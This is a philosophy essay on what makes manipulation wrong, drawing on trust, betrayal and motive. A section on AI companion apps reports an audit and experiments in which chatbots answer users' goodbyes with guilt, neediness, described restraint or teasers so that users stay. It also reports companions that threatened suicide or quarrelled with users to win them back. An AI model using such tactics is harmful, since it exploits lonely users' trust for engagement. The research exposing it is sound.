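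Her financial adviser uses it to sell her a fund. He describes its past returns and changes the subject when she asks about fees. An adviser has even less licence than a doctor, because managing her mood is not part of his job. He may calm her when the market falls, but mainly so that she can think clearly.

Her husband uses it because he wants to move to the town where he grew up. He talks about the garden they could have and never mentions that her journey to work would double. This is the hardest case, because couples rarely agree on terms. If each habitually talks up what they want and expects the other to argue back, he may be doing nothing wrong. But if she leaves practical matters like this to him because he is good at them, she is relying on him much as she relies on the adviser.

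Such terms are vague, which a manipulator can exploit. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to something worse, and another who makes employees speak as if they had volunteered. The employees may know exactly what is going on, but they can't object because part of the deal is that nobody may discuss it.

Baier suggests that trust is appropriate if you would still trust the other person after finding out what they are relying on. Anna would stop trusting Ben if she learned that he was relying on her dread of large bills. Greenspan replies that some objectionable manipulation passes this test. In her example, a department puts a woman with a reputation for high standards in charge of a tenure committee because her colleagues don't want to be seen criticising a female candidate. She may know this, be proud of her standards and agree with her colleagues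 about the candidate, yet still resent that they are using her as a front. So the terms must be fair, as well as the motives being open.

### Courtship

Intimacy could make manipulation either more acceptable or worse. People who live together allow each other many small manoeuvres that they would resent from a colleague. But they also know each other's weaknesses and have mostly stopped guarding against each other.

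The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves harmless manipulation. Suppose a man on a first date pretends to be less keen than he is, chooses a restaurant with flattering light, and tells a well-rehearsed story as if he had just remembered it. His date might do similar things, and if they marry, they may well laugh about it.

Such cases are difficult to explain if manipulation is wrong because it violates autonomy. According to Martin and Strudler's *Much Ado About Truth*, Buss denies that the apparent clash between deception and autonomy explains why deception is sometimes wrong, and thinks it is a metaphysical mistake to see the clash as essential. Buss's view has some appeal in the example, since the man's date still decides for herself whether she likes him.

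Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss about how much autonomy explains. A defender of the autonomy view can say that seduction is wrong when it deceives, and that the man in the restaurant hardly deceives anyone, because everybody knows that people on dates try to look their best. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly by appeal to autonomy, for the stricter view that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even if it involves no force or fraud and exploits no one's desperate circumstances.

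The trust account suggests a different reply: people who are courting are not yet intimate. The man's date has no particular reason to take his coolness at face value, and she would be unwise to. Ten years later, when they are married, he acts cool again to make her so anxious about the marriage that she gives up her evening class. By then she has stopped treating his manner as a tactic and takes it as evidence of how he feels, as spouses usually must if they are to understand each other. So the harmlessness of such tactics in courtship doesn't show that intimacy excuses manipulation.

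Intimacy does not always make manipulation worse. Spouses have more freedom than strangers to steer each other out of bad moods or into trying a new restaurant. They have much less freedom when one has left something to the other's judgement, or when the manipulation depends on their love. Greenspan's view fits this pattern better than any general rule about intimates does.

### Why an adviser may not be indifferent

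A stranger on a train tells Priya that low-cost pension funds usually do best and shows her a chart. He only wants to win the argument, and he has found that people give in when they see the chart. On Klenk's account, he is indifferent and therefore manipulates her. Yet if the chart is accurate, Priya seems to have little to complain about, because she never relied on him to choose it for her benefit.

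Now suppose that Martin, Priya's financial adviser, shows her the same chart because clients who see it tend to sign. The chart is still accurate, and the fund suits her. But she is paying Martin to work out what matters to her decision and help her see it, and he hasn't tried to. He has not done his job, even if she loses nothing by it.

This is why indifference can be culpable in an adviser when it would not be in a stranger. Martin has accepted a duty of loyalty, so he must act in this matter for Priya's benefit and not for his own or anyone else's. He knows that she can't easily check his advice and has probably stopped seeking it elsewhere. If he goes ahead without caring whether his chart helps her understand, he is reckless about what he undertook to do. The stranger has made no such commitment and may not even know that she is listening.

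Hawley might object that Martin is trustworthy so long as he does what he is committed to doing, whatever his motive. One can accept this and still criticise Martin. A watchman may keep watch only because he is afraid of losing his job, but he does have to watch. Likewise, Martin may work only for the money, provided he tries to show Priya what matters. His duty requires him to have this aim, which he can have without any affection for her.

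Jones's view leads more directly to the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, she thinks many motives are compatible with being trustworthy, but indifference is not, because an indifferent person is unlikely to treat someone's reliance on him as a reason to act.

A more sceptical explanation is that duties of loyalty are only precautions. Clients can't monitor advisers, so we demand loyalty to protect them from bad advice. On this view, an indifferent adviser who happens to give good advice has broken a useful rule without wronging anyone. This is probably part of the explanation, but the encyclopedia's entry discusses a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. It seems right that they would not call him trustworthy if they found out. Similarly, Priya could reasonably ask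 for her fee back.

Loyalty does not rule out all manipulation. A devoted doctor who cares only about his patient's health may terrify her into giving up smoking. He is on her side, so he has not betrayed her in the sense that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes. But if she came to him for help in thinking about her habit, he has let her down, because she trusted him to help her make her own decision as well as to protect her health.

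### Whose fault is a betrayal?

This account may not be manipulator-centred, since the stranger and Martin are equally indifferent and the difference between them is Martin's relationship with Priya.

But the relationship doesn't explain the wrong by itself either. If Ben had been honestly mistaken about the roof, he would have had the same relationship with Anna and would not have betrayed her. Similarly, adultery betrays a spouse only because of what the couple promised each other, but we don't usually conclude that the fault lies in the marriage. Ben is at fault for his attitude to Anna, and the relationship explains why he owed her a better one. The account is therefore partly manipulator-centred, but it also needs facts about more than one person.

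Sometimes the fault is in the relationship. Greenspan describes faculty meetings in which everyone is expected to announce a vote before the secret ballot, so that the group will reach a consensus. This custom makes dissent harder for most people even if nobody is orchestrating it, and one could criticise it even if nobody has betrayed a colleague.

The account also has trouble with targets who don't trust the manipulator. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* deals with some of these cases by distinguishing an attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. Jesus knew that Judas would betray him, but relied on Judas to be loyal by keeping him as an apostle. A wife who no longer believes her husband's tears may likewise continue to share her money and plans with him, and he can still betray her.

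But some targets do not even behave trustingly. Greenspan mentions a charity advertisement that tells readers they can help a child or turn the page. She thinks that cornering people in this way can be unfair to them, even for a good cause, because it imposes someone else's agenda on them. The reader may have trusted the charity not to do this, in the sense in which Baier says we trust a stranger in a library not to attack us. But trust in that sense is little more than expecting decent treatment, so we still need to know why the advertisement isn't decent. Betrayal explains why manipulation by a friend or adviser is especially bad, but it is a much less plausible explanation of why manipulation in general is wrong.

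### Saying goodbye to a companion app

AI companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or lover. Replika, one of the best known, advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares". Many of these apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers profit when people keep chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

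They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, rising to more than half in some of the longest conversations. They then audited six popular apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and sent a prewritten goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative.

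They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), that his team had expected a much smaller number.

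To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
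|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Suggesting that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Describing physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper's main claim is that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, though the average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16. But the best tactic kept people less than a minute and a half longer than an ordinary goodbye did.

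Statistical analysis pointed to curiosity and anger as reasons participants stayed, and found no effect of guilt. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. Some reassured Jessie.

In another experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people, the hint about "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In the last study, 1,137 people only read a short exchange with a fictional app. The needy and restraining replies made them more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and think its maker deserved a lawsuit. The hint did not have these effects, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral reply.

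Participants in the experiments were paid, had just met Jessie and said goodbye on instruction, so the results are weak evidence about people who have loved a companion for a year. Guilt might well matter more to those people. One might also doubt that every reply in the audit was manipulative, since a good host also says "You're leaving already?" at the door. But a host usually says it because she wants her guest's company, and she will still help him leave. If an app produces the line because it keeps people online, the same words belong to a different relationship, as the examples of Nadia's friend and her financial adviser also illustrate.

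Nobody seems to have repeated the audit. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a 2026 talk by De Freitas, adds that curiosity draws people in less easily when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion made her doubt her decision to delete the app. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. A third woman's companion would quarrel with her and block her. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, so they may not be typical users.

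General-purpose assistants can behave similarly. One participant had a relationship with ChatGPT. When he said he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

Whether these systems betray their users depends partly on whether they can make commitments. If they can't, a user whose companion promises to stay by her side may feel betrayed when it breaks that promise, but she has only relied on it, as she might rely on an alarm clock. Whether anger at these systems is ever appropriate is a separate question.

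The firm is a better candidate, because it consists of people who can make commitments and who invite users to rely on its product as they would on a friend. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) finds it ironic that companies market companions as providers of care and friendship while using manipulative designs. A firm can't easily defend itself by saying that everybody knows it wants to make money, as they do with estate agents, because estate agents don't offer buyers friendship. If a firm tells lonely people that its product cares about them, it can hardly blame them for lowering their guard.

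Even so, whether the firm betrayed its users depends on what it knew. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the manipulative farewells came from developers' instructions, training or something else, or whether designers knew how common they were. If a firm tested different farewells and kept the ones that made lonely people stay, it took advantage of their trust, and "betrayal" seems the right word. If it never looked at what its companions said to people who were leaving, it let its users down through negligence, though it could not claim ignorance after reading the audit.

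## Whether a state of mind can make an act wrong

What a company knew about its companion app's farewells affects how much it is to blame, but it is less clear whether that knowledge affects whether the farewells were wrong. The same doubt applies to the vice, intention, indifference and bad faith that philosophers attribute to manipulators. Any of these might explain why a manipulator deserves blame without explaining why he ought to have acted differently.

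### The permissibility objection

Stated in full, the doubt is an objection to every manipulator-centred explanation:

1. Whether someone may do something depends on the reasons for and against doing it.
2. His motive for doing it does not usually change those reasons.
3. So his motive does not usually affect whether he may do it.
4. A manipulator's attitude is a fact about his motives, including his reasons for choosing one means of influence over another.
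5. So unless manipulation is an unusual case, his attitude affects how much we should blame him, or what we should think of his character, but not whether he acts wrongly.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Judith Jarvis Thomson supports it in "Self-Defense" (1991) with the example of a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. If he asked whether he may drop the bombs, some philosophers would have to tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. Thomson finds this answer absurd because the pilot needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war, and would learn nothing relevant by examining his own intentions.

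The father whose daughter wants to emigrate is a less violent test. Suppose she asks about the family's medical history and he truthfully tells her about his weak heart. One father is sorry that this will make her feel guilty, while another hopes it will keep her at home. Both use the same words in the same tone. It would be strange to tell the hopeful father that he is not allowed to answer, since his daughter needs the information. He would wrong her if he exaggerated or brought up his heart at every meal, but then he would be acting differently from the other father.

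T. M. Scanlon develops the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He points out that we can use a moral principle either to decide what we may do or to criticise how someone made a decision. A man who keeps a promise only because people are watching has done what he should, but for a poor reason. Scanlon also argues that whether an act is permissible is a question about the options we can choose between. The father can choose whether to answer his daughter, but he can't in the same way choose which reasons move him to answer.

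A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to show that an intention can make an act wrong. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. This is clearly wrong, though an accidental bump would not have been. But Jones's intention need not be what makes it wrong. He could have avoided this particular bump, and he had a strong reason to, because it would make the other man late. A passenger who noticed that her rucksack was about to push someone out would have the same reason to step back, even if she had nothing to gain from the push.

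People sometimes examine their motives before they act, and this seems sensible. A woman about to give a rival "honest feedback" may ask herself whether she just wants to hurt him. Thomson can explain this, because a wish to hurt him might have led her to exaggerate how much he needs the feedback, which gives her a reason to check her judgement. If she finds that he does need to hear it, her spite is no reason to keep quiet, though it may be a reason to let a kinder colleague tell him.

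Indifference in Klenk's sense is harder to set aside because it is partly a gap in deliberation. Martin, the financial adviser, cannot decide to be fond of Priya, but he can ask himself what she needs to know. If he fails to ask and shows her the wrong chart as a result, her needs explain why showing it was wrong. If he would have shown her the same chart even after asking, Scanlon's distinction suggests that only his way of deciding was at fault. Yet Priya seems to have a complaint against him, because she was paying him to think about her needs.

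### Expectations and meanings

Scanlon recognises that an agent's aims sometimes affect what he is permitted to do, because they can indicate what he will do next. Anna has reason to worry about Ben's hidden debts partly because a man who owes money may press her to accept the first offer for the house. The risk of a bad sale counts against Ben's conduct, and his aim matters only because it raises that risk.

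What the other person may expect is more important for manipulation. Priya may expect Martin to be trying to help her decide, and Anna may expect the same of Ben. In these cases the second step of the objection fails. Ben's aim is a reason not to continue the conversation as he does, because he is getting Anna to rely on an aim he does not have. He can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't choose his motives, because he could have told her about them or asked someone else to advise her.

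An agent's reasons for an act can also change what it means to the other person. In one of Scanlon's cases, racial discrimination, an employer who thinks that members of some race are inferior insults them as well as denying them jobs. Many manipulative tactics, such as apologies, compliments and gifts, also depend on their meaning. For example, a man might apologise to his wife only because she stops asking questions when he does. She accepts the apology as a sign of regret that he does not feel.

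But an act's meaning can change without the act becoming impermissible. Suppose Leila asks Graham, a senior colleague, whether she should take a job at another firm. Graham despises her, but he tells her politely and accurately that the firm is about to go bankrupt. If Leila discovered what he thought of her, she might look back on the conversation with some distaste and stop having lunch with him, but she would hardly wish he had said nothing.

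So manipulation is sometimes one of Scanlon's exceptions. Ben, Martin and the insincere husband do things that would have been permissible if their aims had been the ones the other person was entitled to assume. The teenager who openly nags for a phone is different, because she would wear her parents down just as much if she kept asking out of anxious habit.

### Hursthouse and Slote on right action

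Virtue ethicists can challenge the objection's first step. They may agree that a good person responds to reasons but hold that whether an act is right depends on character or motive.

Rosalind Hursthouse proposes in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. By this standard, the considerate man who guilt-trips his sister acts wrongly even though he lacks Baron's vice of manipulativeness, because a virtuous brother would not have done it.

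Her standard also gives a sensible verdict on Graham. A virtuous colleague would tell Leila about the bankruptcy, so Graham does the right thing, though not in a virtuous spirit. But his own attitude plays no part in this verdict, because Hursthouse compares what he did with what somebody else would have done. This is a problem for a manipulator-centred explanation. Including the motive in the description of the act would make his attitude count, since a virtuous person would never advise Leila out of contempt, but it would also imply that a child who shares his sweets only to please his mother acts wrongly, which is too harsh.

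A virtuous brother wouldn't use a guilt trip, presumably because he would see that it is unfair to exploit his sister's affection. If so, it seems that the unfairness makes the guilt trip wrong and that the virtuous brother is just good at noticing it. Hursthouse doesn't have to deny this, since she does not try to define right action without using moral terms. Her standard may help us recognise wrongful manipulation even if it doesn't explain what makes it wrong.

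Judging acts by what a virtuous person would do is less helpful to people who are trying to change. Robert Johnson argued in "Virtue and Right" (2003) that someone with a bad character may have to do things that no virtuous person would characteristically do. A habitual manipulator might be right to ask his wife to tell him whenever he starts flattering her, though a virtuous husband would have no reason to ask.

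In *Morals from Motives* (2001), Michael Slote makes the rightness of an act depend on the agent's actual motives, as a manipulator-centred explanation requires. Roughly, an act is acceptable if it comes from care for other people, or at least does not come from malice or indifference towards them. Whether Graham acts rightly then depends on whether his contempt motivates his advice. If he despises Leila but tells her about the bankruptcy because he thinks colleagues should help each other, Slote can approve. If he tells her only because he enjoys showing her how little she knows, Slote must say he acts wrongly.

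This is difficult to accept, since Graham would also act wrongly if he maliciously kept the news to himself. Slote considers a similar case from Henry Sidgwick, in which a prosecutor does his duty out of malice. Slote could reply that people need not act on their worst motives, and that a malicious prosecutor can hand the case to someone else. But Graham may be the only person who knows about the bankruptcy. Anyone who cared about Leila would urge him to tell her, whatever his motive, and it seems odd to urge someone to act wrongly.

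Slote's view is also too lenient toward some manipulators. Amélie interferes in people's lives out of warmth, and the devoted doctor who terrifies his patient into quitting smoking is thinking only of her health. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), Slote argues that respecting people's autonomy is a matter of empathy with their point of view. He could say that Amélie and the doctor do not care in the right way, because they ignore how their targets want to run their own lives. This reply is plausible, but it shifts attention from how kindly they feel to whether they consider something they owe to other people.

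### Does manipulation have a wrong of its own?

In "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation" (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that the wrongness of manipulation needs no special explanation. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it influences someone's practical reasoning in a way that infringes one of the person's other rights against interference. She adds in the abstract that these rights, though sometimes called "autonomy rights", are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

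Gibert's argument relies on examples of manipulation that seem to wrong nobody. Parmer (2024) describes several in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Gibert. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe to make him take foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. In each case someone makes another person's reasoning worse, and Gibert thinks there is nothing to apologise for. If she is right, worsening a person's reasoning isn't wrong in itself.

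Gibert argues against people who explain the wrongness of manipulation by what happens to the target's reasoning. But Parmer points out that Gibert's examples threaten any theory on which manipulation is wrong by default, including one that appeals to a lack of respect. They certainly threaten an explanation based on indifference, since neither the saleswoman nor the basketball player chooses her method in order to reveal reasons.

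Parmer doubts that the examples are as innocent as they look, since people disagree about the ethics of sales tactics and trash talk. The hostage case seems weak for another reason. Imprisoning people is wrong by default, but the police owe the hostage-taker no apology for locking him up, because he gave up some of his ordinary protection by taking hostages. He may have given up some of his protection against manipulation too. Parmer suggests that competitive conventions can exempt players of games from a rule that applies elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron also thinks the presumption against manipulation does not hold in every setting.

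Gibert also has to find an independent right for every case of wrongful manipulation. In one of her examples, Molly and her friend Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue wouldn't want him. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. He also asks why people so often complain of manipulation if the real wrong is always something else.

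Emotional blackmail is a harder case for Gibert. Irving might let Tonya see that he will end their friendship if she moves abroad. Tonya has no right to his friendship, and he is free to tell her how he feels. It is hard to name a right that he infringes, except perhaps a right not to be controlled through her affection, which sounds very like a right against manipulation. Gibert could reply that some emotional blackmail is unkind without wronging anyone, but many people who have experienced it would disagree.

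Massimo Renzo criticises Gibert's view in "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (2025). His own account, in "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (2025), describes a wrong that belongs to manipulation itself, which her view leaves out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses their ability to reason for his own ends rather than bypassing it. Renzo thinks this is a special way of treating a person as a means. It applies even when the manipulator is trying to help someone reach her own goal, because he does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

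This explains Molly's case well. She relies on Tom to conclude that he has no chance with Sue, so his own reasoning keeps him away from her. We can see why he might feel used without appealing to a separate right against being misled. The account less clearly covers Irving, whose threat, like Mark's, may give his target a real reason to yield. Renzo must also explain why the basketball player is allowed to turn an opponent's reasoning against him, perhaps by saying that people who play competitive games accept this kind of treatment.

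Renzo holds that the manipulator's intention is part of what makes manipulation wrong, but not all of it. Suppose Molly is gossiping about Sue's former boyfriends when she sees Tom's face fall. She realises what he has concluded and can't be bothered to correct him. She has let him down, even though she hasn't used his reasoning for any purpose. She would have done something worse if she had gossiped in order to lead him to that conclusion.

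### Three more modest claims

A defender of manipulator-centred explanations can give up the claim that the manipulator's attitude explains the wrong of manipulation in general. The strongest claim left is that the attitude sometimes makes an otherwise permissible act wrong. Scanlon's exceptions support this claim in the cases of Ben and Martin, but even there the attitude makes the act wrong only in combination with what Anna and Priya may expect.

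The attitude might also make an existing wrong worse. One husband sulks until his wife gives up her evening at the theatre because he has a bad temper and doesn't control it. Another does so because he has learned that sulking works. Both have treated their wives unfairly, but the second has also used his wife's concern for him to get his way. This seems to make the wrong itself worse, rather than only making him more to blame for the same wrong. If he were only more to blame, he could make amends by apologising for spoiling the evening and admitting that he did it on purpose. His wife would probably want him to apologise for the tactic as well, since it is part of what he did to her, and she might want this even if his upbringing partly excuses him. So the claim seems right about many cases of pressure, where the target already has a complaint and the manipulator's attitude adds to it.

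The weakest claim is that the attitude only shows something bad about the manipulator's character. This is true of Graham, and of the father who truthfully answers his daughter's question in the hope that she will stay. If Leila learned of Graham's contempt, he might owe her an apology for the contempt, but not for the advice. The claim also best describes Klenk's politician if she openly admits why she chose her arguments.

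Galletti, in *Etica della manipolazione*, gives character a similarly limited role. On his account, manipulation is presumptively wrong because of the relationship between the people involved, and character traits, consequences and rights are supplementary considerations.

The salesperson who tells a subscriber that people who cancel usually regret it could fall under more than one of these claims. If he has no idea whether this is true, he wrongs her even if it is, because she is entitled to assume he has some grounds for saying it. If he has checked the figures and quotes them only because doing so keeps customers, he has given her what she can reasonably expect from a salesperson.

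## Wrongful manipulation when no one is culpable

The salesperson at least knows he is trying to keep a customer. Other people manipulate without realising it, and some of them are too young or too ill to deserve much blame. If their manipulation is still wrong, it is hard to see how a fault in the manipulator could make it wrong.

Marcia Baron writes about unwitting manipulators in "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation" (2014). *Mens rea* is the legal term for the state of mind that makes someone guilty of a crime. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, Baron thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator only has to intend to get his way, not to mislead his target or make her feel anything she shouldn't.

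Suppose Paula wants her colleague Dev to swap shifts so she can go to a concert. She tells him how tired she is, mentions a favour she did him in the spring, and says their manager would be impressed. She hasn't planned any of this and just keeps talking until he agrees. Noggle's 1996 account implies that she does not manipulate Dev, because she isn't trying to make him feel more indebted than she thinks he ought to. Baron's account seems better here, since it implies that she does manipulate him, provided she can see that she may be misleading or cornering him and carries on regardless.

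Baron also claims that the manipulator need not be aware of his aim. This is plausible, since people often act on aims they haven't admitted to themselves. A man may drive home past his ex-wife's house for weeks before he realises why. But the claim is difficult to combine with recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk. Someone can notice that his remarks are upsetting his sister without noticing what he wants from her, but if he notices neither, he is at most negligent, unless Baron uses "reckless" more loosely than lawyers do.

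### Joan's gifts

Kate Manne's contribution to the same volume, "Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive", describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem meant to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne later adds that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. For example, Joan might resolve not to make anyone uncomfortable this Christmas and still buy her nephew an extravagant watch.

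In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne assumes that manipulative behaviour is intentional, but she doesn't think that people always see their own intentions clearly, so she need not hold that Joan manipulates by accident. She also allows that a manipulator may be "merely obtuse" rather than unscrupulous.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can reply that Joan is not manipulative. On this view, she is a lonely woman who gives too much, and her relatives feel guilty because they know they have neglected her. This is surely true of some people who fit Joan's description. To find out whether it is true of Joan, we could look at how she reacts when a gift doesn't make anyone feel guilty. Suppose her nephew thanks her cheerfully and doesn't ring again until the following Christmas. If she is simply glad that he likes the watch, she was probably not trying to make him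 feel guilty. But if she is wounded, tells his mother what it cost, and buys him something more expensive the next year, a wish to make him feel guilty explains her behaviour better than generosity does.

It is harder to deny that this second Joan is manipulative. If she were not, she would become manipulative by admitting to herself what she wanted, even if she went on giving the same gifts for the same reason. Self-deception would then be a way to avoid manipulating people. It seems better to say that she was manipulative all along and that her self-deception affects how much she is to blame. She may be negligent if her relatives have often hinted at the problem, but perhaps nothing has ever given her cause to question her motives.

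### Small children and people with personality disorders

A four-year-old who wants another bedtime story tells his father, "Mummy loves me more than you do." He has said this before, and it worked. He doesn't understand that his father, who is newly divorced, will lie awake thinking about it.

Most of the attitudes that philosophers attribute to manipulators are too sophisticated for this boy. He has no view about what his father ought to feel, so he can't be trying to make his father fall short of it. He isn't aware of any risk, so he isn't reckless. But he chooses the sentence because it gets him stories, which is enough to make him a manipulator on Klenk's definition. The definition includes him only because it requires so little, and we wouldn't seriously blame a four-year-old for anything it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that children often manipulate because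 they have no equally effective way to get what they want, which is another reason to be lenient.

Adults with personality disorders are a harder case because they usually understand much more about other people. Suppose a woman with borderline personality disorder tells her partner, who is packing for a work trip, that she doesn't know whether she will be safe on her own. If she is terrified and simply telling him the truth, she has given him a good reason to stay and has not manipulated him. But even if her fear is real, she may also have learned over the years, without realizing it, that people stay when she says this, and she may be saying it partly for that reason.

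To the extent that the second is true, her conduct is manipulative in the same way as the second Joan's gifts. Her illness may make her much less blameworthy, since panic makes it hard for her to choose her words. Her partner could accept this and still think it unfair that he can never leave the house without a crisis.

### Klenk on manipulated behaviour

Klenk approaches such cases from the target's side. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he distinguishes manipulated from manipulative behaviour because we can learn almost nothing about the effect on the target from an account of what the manipulator does.

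Joel Rudinow gives an example, which Klenk does not use, of manipulation through an honest intermediary. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks a psychiatrist to admit him. She isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to agree. The officer has been honest with her, yet she is a victim of manipulation. The malingerer is still a manipulator in this example, but Klenk thinks there can be manipulation without any manipulator.

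On his definition, behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. "Behaviour" includes beliefs and feelings as well as actions, and an injustice is a violation of a right or entitlement. Othello believes that Desdemona has betrayed him because Iago has deceived him. If a bad dream or the onset of insanity had caused the belief, it would have been just as false, but nobody would say he had been manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. Klenk concludes that the belief is manipulated because of an injustice in its history.

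The idea comes from David Enoch's work on people whose preferences have adapted to oppression. Klenk discusses Vasanti, an Indian woman described by Martha Nussbaum, who after years in an abusive marriage thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. Someone like Vasanti may endorse this attitude on reflection, so it is hard to say that it is not her own. Enoch thinks the attitude is defective because injustice caused it. Klenk adds that this makes it manipulated, even if nobody ever tried to change her mind about marriage.

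### A machine in Iago's place

Klenk then asks us to imagine Iago as a cyborg like Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* who feigns love for an engineer so that he will help her escape. Klenk thinks whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs in the play would be equally wrong with them here. Othello's complaint would not depend on whether the cyborg had real intentions.

But it is hard to picture this cyborg without imagining that it wants to ruin Othello. Suppose instead that Othello owns a mechanical parrot that produces sentences at random and happens to produce every line that Iago speaks to him. If he believes the parrot and kills Desdemona, he seems to be in the same position as if he had believed a bad dream.

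Klenk's explanation of the original case also makes the substitution difficult. He says the injustice that Othello suffers is Iago's disregard for whether Othello sees good reasons, and a machine that cannot have or lack regard for anything cannot commit that injustice. Klenk therefore needs a different injustice, and he suggests that people are entitled to the truth. However, an honest messenger who brings Othello false news also leaves him without the truth, but does not manipulate him. If the entitlement rules out only some ways of giving people false beliefs, we need to know which ones. The natural answer is those in which someone means to deceive or doesn't care about the truth, but then the explanation depends on the manipulator's attitude again.

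### Does every manipulated act involve an injustice?

Klenk considers apparent counterexamples, including flirting, sulking to get a partner's attention, and manipulating people who have consented to take part in an experiment. He replies that an injustice can be trivial and that the behaviour can be permissible, or even welcome, on balance. This reply fits the case of the four-year-old quite well, since the father may have a small claim that people not use his fears against him, and the boy can infringe that claim without being to blame.

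The reply is less convincing about flirting. Klenk says that when flirting leads to manipulated behaviour, it does so because it involves manipulative behaviour, which is itself an injustice. But a critic doubts that this kind of manipulation is unjust, so Klenk needs to name a right that the flirt violates and that we have some other reason to believe in.

Klenk handles games differently. Suppose Iago makes a series of chess moves so that Othello will expect an attack on one side of the board, and then attacks on the other. Klenk says that Othello is perhaps fooled or duped but not manipulated, because no rule of chess requires Iago to care whether Othello sees his reasons. One can accept this about chess, but it is harder to accept about an interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where her bomb is. Perhaps she has no right that he deal openly with her about a bomb she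 has planted. Klenk's account would then imply that the interrogator has not manipulated her, but he clearly has.

Klenk also holds the converse, that behaviour is manipulated whenever an injustice explains it in the relevant way. He has to exclude Enoch's example of a kidnapped woman who develops a passion for the piano because there is almost nothing else in the cellar. He says the injustice isn't essential to her passion, since she would have acquired it in similar circumstances without the injustice, such as being snowed in with a piano. But if a worker becomes angry and goes on strike because her employer has withheld her wages, her anger depends entirely on the injustice and yet is not manipulated. Klenk also implies that a city manipulates people if its underpasses are so low that some of them cannot reach a public beach, but "excludes" seems a better word.

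Klenk's most general argument is that injustice would explain why people agree about cases of manipulation but not about what makes them manipulation. In an unpublished experiment, Klenk, Xun Liu and Jeffrey Hancock showed people short descriptions of clear cases, such as Othello's. The participants agreed that these were manipulation but disagreed about whether the target was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. If only one of these features mattered, many participants would have been mistaken about what manipulation is. Klenk finds this unlikely in a species that evolved to detect cheats. He proposes that the participants were all responding to injustice.

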